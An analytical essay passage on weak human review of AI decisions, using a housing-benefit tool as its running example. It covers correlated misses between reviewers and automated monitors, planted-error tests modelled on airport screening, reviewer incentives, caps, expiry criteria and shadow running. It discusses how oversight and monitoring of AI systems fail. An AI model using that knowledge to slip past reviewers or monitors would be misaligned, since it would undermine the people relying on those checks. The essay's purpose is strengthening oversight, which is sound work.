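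Economists have studied a similar trade-off in how quickly to adopt AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods in which wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to be discovered. For example, suppose that using the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, that the harm, if it exists, is 2, and that both periods count equally.

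If the chance of harm is 60%, a planner who considered only the first period would not launch the technology, because the benefit of 1 minus the expected harm of 1.2 is a loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether the harm exists. If the planner can withdraw the technology, she has a 40% chance of a second period with the benefit and no harm. That chance is worth 0.4, which exceeds the first-period loss, so she should launch. If she can't withdraw it, she should not launch at all. At a 50% chance of harm, she should launch fully if she can withdraw the technology and at half scale if she can't.

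Gans assumes that full use always reveals the harm, so a period without bad news is reassuring. An agency that relies on a weak reviewer can't assume this, because the reviewer could miss the harm throughout the first period.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) is more cautious, concluding that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans attributes the difference to how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the risks just by waiting, whereas in his model they learn only if somebody uses the technology.

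The housing agency could run the tool on last year's claims, whose correct outcomes it mostly knows, and find many errors without sending any letters. But only real use will show how well the tool handles new kinds of claim, or how staff behave once they depend on it. The agency shouldn't expose families to irreversible harm to learn something it could have learned from past claims.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses what it has learned to release or withdraw the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly treats a pilot as a way to gather information before a firm takes on the unrecoverable cost of full deployment. Learning is therefore a better reason to use a weak reviewer in a small pilot than in a full launch, when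 the agency may already have dismissed the staff it would need to return to its old process.

### When both checks miss the same failures

The break-even values assume that the caseworker and the stronger control catch failures independently. They might instead catch the same ones, or she might catch exactly the ones that the control misses. With *d* still at 15% and *D* at 80%, the break-even *q* changes as follows:

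| Overlap between their catches | *s* = 50% | *s* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The control catches everything she catches | 23% | 6% |
| Independent | 26% | 10% |
| She catches only failures the control misses | 38% | 23% |

The overlap between the reviewer and the control matters most when the agency is likely to adopt the control, because the two checks then usually operate together. If the reviewer only repeats what the control does, she adds nothing once it is in place.

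Assuming that two checkers' errors are independent can make the pair look much safer than it is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 6% of hazards. But if the AI spots only hazards that the researcher would have spotted anyway, both miss 20%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes more generally that a second checker adds nothing if its misses are perfectly correlated with the first one's.

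Separately built checks often fail together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for every version to handle.

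Missing information may be a common cause of shared failures. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the systems together caught 93, so using several helped. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Likewise, an automated check that reads only the caseworker's screen would miss the foster-care error too, while one that reads the payroll records might catch it.

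Correlated errors can also make a hospital overestimate *d*, because a doctor who is right 90% of the time may catch fewer than 90% of an AI's mistakes. In an invented audit from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The clinician working alone would be right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, instead of the 90.5% that independence implies. Seeing the model's answer first could lower the 80% further.

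Displacement and shared blindness are worse together. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three reasons why extra guards might make a site less secure. Overconfidence alone did not make the extra guards counterproductive, but it left the site close to a critical point, where a failure common to all the guards could easily do serious damage.

### Which of the numbers are guesses

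| Number | How much anyone knows about it |
|---|---|
| *d*, the reviewer's detection rate | Measured in many experiments, with widely varying results |
| False overrides | Measured in some of the same experiments |
| *D*, the stronger control's catch rate | Measurable for known failures, a guess for unknown ones |
| *g*, the increase in use | Only indirect evidence from experiments and surveys |
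| *s*, the chance of the stronger control without review | A guess |
| *q*, the displacement | A guess, with loose analogies from other fields |

Even measured catch rates vary widely. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human working alongside AI agents caught 12% of the agents' errors in each of two experiments and 26% in a third. The agents also caught errors, so the human might have caught more working alone. With *s* at 50%, these rates put the break-even *q* at 20% and 53%. At the 44% that the education experts achieved, displacement couldn't cancel the gain. An agency that hasn't measured its own caseworker's catch rate could therefore reach almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient experiment.

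When an agency has to guess a number, it can still test how much the result depends on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this in a simulation of the US food-benefit programme. The main version assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags for them. When reviewers check only flagged cases, varying this rate from 60% to 100% raises the number of jurisdictions that reach the error target from 17 to 21. No such adjustment covers the kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

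The agency can't observe *s* because it can't know what it would have done without a caseworker. It could estimate *s* from how often it has restricted similar systems that had no reviewer, though it may have had too few such systems.

The nearest evidence for *q* comes from the carbon-tax experiments. Offering people a weaker green-energy policy reduced support for the tax by 12% to 42% of its original level, although some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. If weak review displaced stronger controls to the same degree, which is far from certain, it would do net harm across that whole range when *s* is 80%. When *s* is 50%, it could do net good or net harm.

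## How can weak review be kept from replacing stronger controls?

The housing agency can't observe *q*, the fraction by which a caseworker's presence lowers the chance of a stronger control, but it can reduce *q* by showing decision-makers how few errors she catches. It can also help her catch more, limit how widely it uses the tool while she is the main safeguard, and make each error she catches more likely to lead to a repair. Or it can refuse to launch the tool until it has evidence that her review works.

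### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To show how much the caseworker catches, the agency has to measure her detection rate, *d*. Airports have done this with their baggage screeners for decades, because real bombs turn up too rarely to judge a screener by how many she finds. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system shows her that it was planted, and she checks the bag again without it. In the EU, screeners who miss too many planted threats have to take extra training.

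In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item in a covert test.

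But the screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. A planted-error score can therefore show which reviewers are better and whether they are improving, but it may overstate how many real errors they catch.

Part of the reason is that some planted images look fake. For example, a projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. It estimated that without the most revealing kind of flaw, the miss rate at one airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so fake-looking images probably explain little of the gap. Screeners may also remember images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues saw scores rise over the four years and couldn't tell whether the screeners had become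 more skilled or more familiar with the images.

Measuring one person's detection rate takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a rough comparison, and more before a low score would justify retraining. If the housing agency plants errors in 2% of a pilot's 200 claims a week, it will take 25 weeks to plant 100. If the caseworker catches 15 of them, her true detection rate for errors of that kind could be from about 9% to 23%. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends pooling data and using a large library of threats that resembles what screeners need to find.

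Planted errors can also show managers when to change the work. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload. Asking reviewers how well they are checking is a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote software. The overseers were confident in their checking but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

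### Errors nobody thought to plant

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. This is a serious limit in early deployment, when the main reason to have a reviewer is to find unknown failures.

The bias probably makes reviewers look better than they are. The agency tends to warn its staff about the errors it knows of, and those errors are often easy to spot. Suppose the agency can plant the kinds of error that account for 60% of the tool's errors. If the caseworker catches 30% of those and 5% of the rest, the test will put her detection rate at 30%, but her true rate is 20%.

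*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make planted errors. The agency can alter a correct output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes unlike the tool's own. Or it can reuse mistakes that the tool made and someone later corrected. These are more realistic, but a new tool has few of them.

The agency could also run surprise tests. When auditors find a new kind of error, the developers can fix it at once, while the agency plants a few old examples in the caseworker's queue before telling her about it. Her score would show how well she catches an error that nobody warned her about. It would still somewhat overstate how well she catches unknown failures in general, because the tests include only errors that auditors managed to find.

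### What it costs to keep someone looking

A caseworker's detection rate will fall below the measured rate if they stop trying. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study how much an organisation has to pay people to keep checking an AI. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their finding that the required pay rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

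For example, suppose that checking a claim carefully takes the caseworker a dollar's worth of effort and catches half of the tool's errors. Approving the claim unread takes no effort and catches none. The agency can't see how carefully she checks, so it pays her for each decision that turns out to be right.

Her effort changes the result only when the tool is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability *p* × *d*, where *p* is the tool's failure rate. A payment of *R* per correct decision is therefore worth the effort only if *R* × *p* × *d* is at least a dollar:

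| Tool's failure rate | Payment needed per correct decision |
|---|---|
| 5% | $40 |
| 1% | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 |

The agency would pay this on almost every claim, since almost every decision is right whether or not she checks it. Yin and colleagues prove that under any formula that ties pay only to the accuracy of the final decisions, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the tool's error rate approaches zero.

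They propose paying a bonus for catching planted errors instead. If 2% of claims contain a planted error and careful checking catches half of them, a bonus of $100 makes the effort worthwhile. The bonus costs the agency about a dollar per claim on average, however rare the tool's real errors become. The agency could also pay the reviewer a bounty for each real error she catches, but it would have to confirm every one. Either payment would encourage her to overturn more correct decisions unless the agency also penalised false overrides.

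This theory assumes that people put in only as much effort as they are rewarded for. But a caseworker may check carefully because she cares about the families, and most caseworkers earn a salary rather than a fee per decision. Yin and colleagues test their scheme only on simulated workers who behave as the model assumes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in people's work with AI as largely unexplored. The direction of the effect is still plausible because it matches the simulator experiments, in which people watched automation less closely when it rarely failed.

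This is mildly encouraging for early use. In the example, keeping the caseworker alert costs one-fifth as much when the tool fails 5% of the time as when it fails 1% of the time. An agency therefore gets the best value from her review just after launch. As developers fix the tool, the agency should expect either her attention to fall or her cost to rise, which is a reason to plan from the start for her review to end.

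Wharton's summary suggests that checking takes less effort when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. The agency could send the caseworker mainly the claims the tool handles badly, such as those with unusual income. Her queue would then contain more errors to find, but few of the claims where an unexpected failure might appear. Adding a random sample of ordinary claims would preserve some chance of finding such failures.

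Reviewers may prefer this arrangement too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops did not record how many errors each method caught.

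Even a motivated caseworker can lose the skill she needs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing a system wears down the abilities required to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes regular practice without the system, as pilots get by flying without autopilot. If the caseworker decided some claims each week before seeing the tool's recommendation, she would stay in practice and give the agency an independent answer to compare with the tool's. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether judging first improves the final decision, so the agency should not count on that benefit.

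### Giving review only the credit it has earned

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment for the 737 MAX that pilots would always recover from a fault. An agency can avoid this mistake by assuming the caseworker will catch no more errors than her measured detection rate supports.

Suppose the tool gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and the agency has promised no more errors than the old procedure's 30. If tests with planted errors show that the caseworker catches between 9% and 23% of them, a cautious assessment would use 9%, which leaves about 45 errors. The agency then has to prevent or catch another 15 by other means, perhaps with a payroll check or a bar on refusals. Because the assessment records this shortfall, her review can't make the stronger control look unnecessary. For failures that nobody has identified, the assessment should assume she catches almost none, unless surprise tests show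 otherwise.

Manheim and Homewood similarly want anyone who relies on a human in the loop to give a substantive argument that the arrangement works. The carbon-tax experiments offer some evidence that such candour makes a weaker policy less likely to displace a stronger one, although the researchers did more than disclose how little the weaker policy would achieve.

The agency also needs to know what its caseworker and automated checks catch together, since they may catch the same errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across everything an AI system does and counting how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. That test includes cases that no monitor covers and no person sees.

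Managers who choose the planted errors can choose easy ones. An independent contractor's results indicated that covert tests by the TSA, the US airport security agency, probably overstated its screeners' performance, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) later found that the two TSA offices running such tests had not fully documented why they chose particular scenarios.

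Tests by outsiders can produce very different results. In 2015, Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers got past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of about 80% two years later. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including pat-downs, so we can't compare them directly with the scores for reading X-rays. But they show why an agency shouldn't rely on a good score in one part of the process, or on a test it set for itself.

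Regulators could require this kind of evidence. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that inspections under the EU's AI Act will fall between a checklist and an experiment on whether oversight works. Checklists take few resources, but a caseworker who misses four errors in five could pass one. Experiments need people who know how to run user studies, and a small housing agency may not employ any.

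### Caps and expiry dates

A cap on use limits *g*, the growth in claims that a reviewer's presence may encourage. The agency could cap the tool at 200 claims a week and raise the cap only when it has hired enough staff to keep the time per claim the same. A cap also reduces the damage an error does while developers fix it. If they need eight weeks to fix the foster-care error, the tool will make it about 40 more times at 5,000 claims a week, but once or twice at 200.

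Restrictions on what the tool may do matter even more when a mistake could make a family lose its home. The agency could let the tool approve claims but leave every refusal to staff, or hold each refusal for two weeks so the family can reply. These limits work better in software than in a manual, which a busy manager can ignore. Some developers already limit their systems this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI agents, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This shows that such limits are practical, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm.

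A cap lasts only as long as managers resist raising it. A backlog of claims creates pressure to raise it, and the families waiting for payment have a good argument. The agency therefore needs exit criteria, written before launch, that say what evidence would justify a change. For example:

- If the caseworker catches fewer than 30% of planted errors after six months, the tool may no longer recommend refusals.
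- If auditors who catch 80% of errors find no wrong refusals among 3,750, the agency can stop checking refusals in advance and audit a sample.
- If the agency has met neither condition after a year, its permission to use the tool expires.

The second criterion uses the rule of three, adjusted for errors that auditors miss, to set an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the rate of wrong refusals. None of the criteria uses the caseworker's own log, because a caseworker who notices no errors would make the tool look safe.

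Whether the expiry date applies to the review or to permission to use the tool matters as much as the date itself. If only the review expires, the agency keeps using the tool without a caseworker checking it, whereas if permission expires, the people who want to keep the tool have to produce evidence for doing so. In Utah's prescription pilot, the physicians' review expires.

Expiry dates don't always end the measures they apply to. In 2001, the US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the others, which lapsed in 2020. Dates for introducing stronger controls can also slip, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties. Two examples don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a deadline is more likely to force a decision than to determine its outcome.

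A housing agency that had dismissed its experienced staff would find it very hard to stop using the tool on its expiry date. An agency could make that date credible by keeping enough people who can decide claims by hand and publishing the caseworker's detection rate before anyone votes on an extension. Keeping those people uses up some of the savings that made the tool attractive, so agencies may resist.

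### From a catch to a repair

The caseworker's review makes a stronger control more likely only if the people who could build it learn what she found. The agency can start by recording more about each correction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies track whether a person reviewed the work AI produces, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how severe they were, and whether people found them during the review or later. Recording when each error was found is particularly useful to the agency, because errors found after the caseworker's approval are the ones she missed.

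Records of how well reviewers perform help only if the organisation collects and acts on them, and it can be slow to do so even after years of measurement. GAO (2016) found that some US airports had not sent their planted-threat results to the TSA's national database, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA has since fixed this. It also improved its covert tests, but its new process for dealing with the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked, according to HSToday's account of GAO's 2019 review.

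One remedy is to measure the delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the time from an AI's action to the fix into three parts: the wait for a monitor to flag the action, the wait for a person to review the flag, and the wait for someone to fix the problem. If the housing agency measured each part, it could see whether reports were waiting for someone to read them or for a developer to fix the problem.

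Someone also has to be able to stop the tool in the meantime. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a person's mere presence does not meet this requirement. The agency could let any caseworker who finds three similar wrong refusals suspend refusals for that group until a developer replies. Some suspensions would be mistakes, but each would only send a few claims back to staff. However, caseworkers will stop using this power if managers blame them for the delays.

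Liability affects whether anyone pays to fix a fault. In the earlier example, the supplier would spend $50,000 on a repair to avoid $80,000 in compensation, but not if the caseworker's signature made the agency liable for half, because the supplier would then owe only $40,000. The agency could write into the contract that her signature doesn't reduce what the supplier owes. By the same logic, the agency should answer to the families itself rather than pass the blame to her.

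EU law is about to make some of these claims easier to bring. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But liability works only for harm that people notice and pursue. It can also discourage honest records, because an agency that expects to be sued may prefer not to have a log of the errors its caseworker found.

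### Requiring evidence before launch

Under all these measures, the agency launches the tool and then watches it. Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would require the agency to justify the tool in writing before launching it. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, even if a person checked every output.

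The agency must show both that the human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Until it has that evidence and public approval, it keeps deciding claims through its existing process.

This would change the comparison behind the argument for weak review. An agency could no longer defend the caseworker's review as better than an unchecked tool, because an unchecked tool would not be an option. Someone would have to show that her review makes the tool better than the existing procedure.

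One objection is that this evidence can't exist before launch, because nobody can measure how well a caseworker catches a tool's unknown failures until the tool has handled real claims. If approval required that measurement, no new tool could launch, and people would go on suffering from the old procedure's mistakes.

Trials can supply some of the evidence on how well reviewers catch errors. The physicians who listened to heart sounds and the professionals who chose between job applicants were in experiments where no patient or applicant depended on their answers. An agency could run a similar trial by planting errors among closed claims and giving its own caseworkers the usual four minutes to review the tool's recommendations. People may concentrate harder in an experiment than in routine work, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

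Shadow running can supply much of the rest. The tool processes new claims as they arrive, but staff decide them by hand without seeing its output, which isn't used in any letter. Someone then examines the claims on which the tool and the staff disagree. Suppose the agency does this for 5,000 claims, and the tool is wrong on 5% and staff on 3%. If their mistakes are independent and each claim is a choice between paying and refusing, they will disagree on about 385 claims. At 20 minutes each, examining those would take about 128 hours.

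Comparing the tool's decisions with those staff make by hand is also a better way to discover failures than weak review. If an error affects one claim in 1,000, staff get 97% of the affected claims right, and examiners recognise the tool's mistake 80% of the time, the agency has about a 98% chance of discovering the error within 5,000 claims. A caseworker who reviews the tool's decisions and catches 15% of errors has a 53% chance, and families receive the wrong letters she misses. The main extra work is examining disagreements, since the agency already pays staff to decide claims by hand.

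Shadow running misses mistakes that staff and the tool both make. If both treat the foster-care allowance as wages, their decisions will match and nobody will investigate. Shadow running also can't show how claimants will respond to the tool's letters or how fraudsters will adapt to the tool. Because the caseworker never sees the tool's recommendations, it can't measure how often she would catch errors in them, or show whether she would still check carefully after a year of mostly correct ones.

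An agency can answer those last questions only by putting the tool into real use, so Green's standard is too strict if it demands complete evidence in advance. The agency could reasonably seek approval in two steps. It would use the trials and the shadow run to justify a small live pilot in which the tool can't refuse anyone, and it would need the pilot's results to justify anything larger. Public approval can still become a formality if the reviewing body lacks the time or expertise to question the agency's figures. The body's signature could then reassure people just as the caseworker's does, even though its review is also weak.
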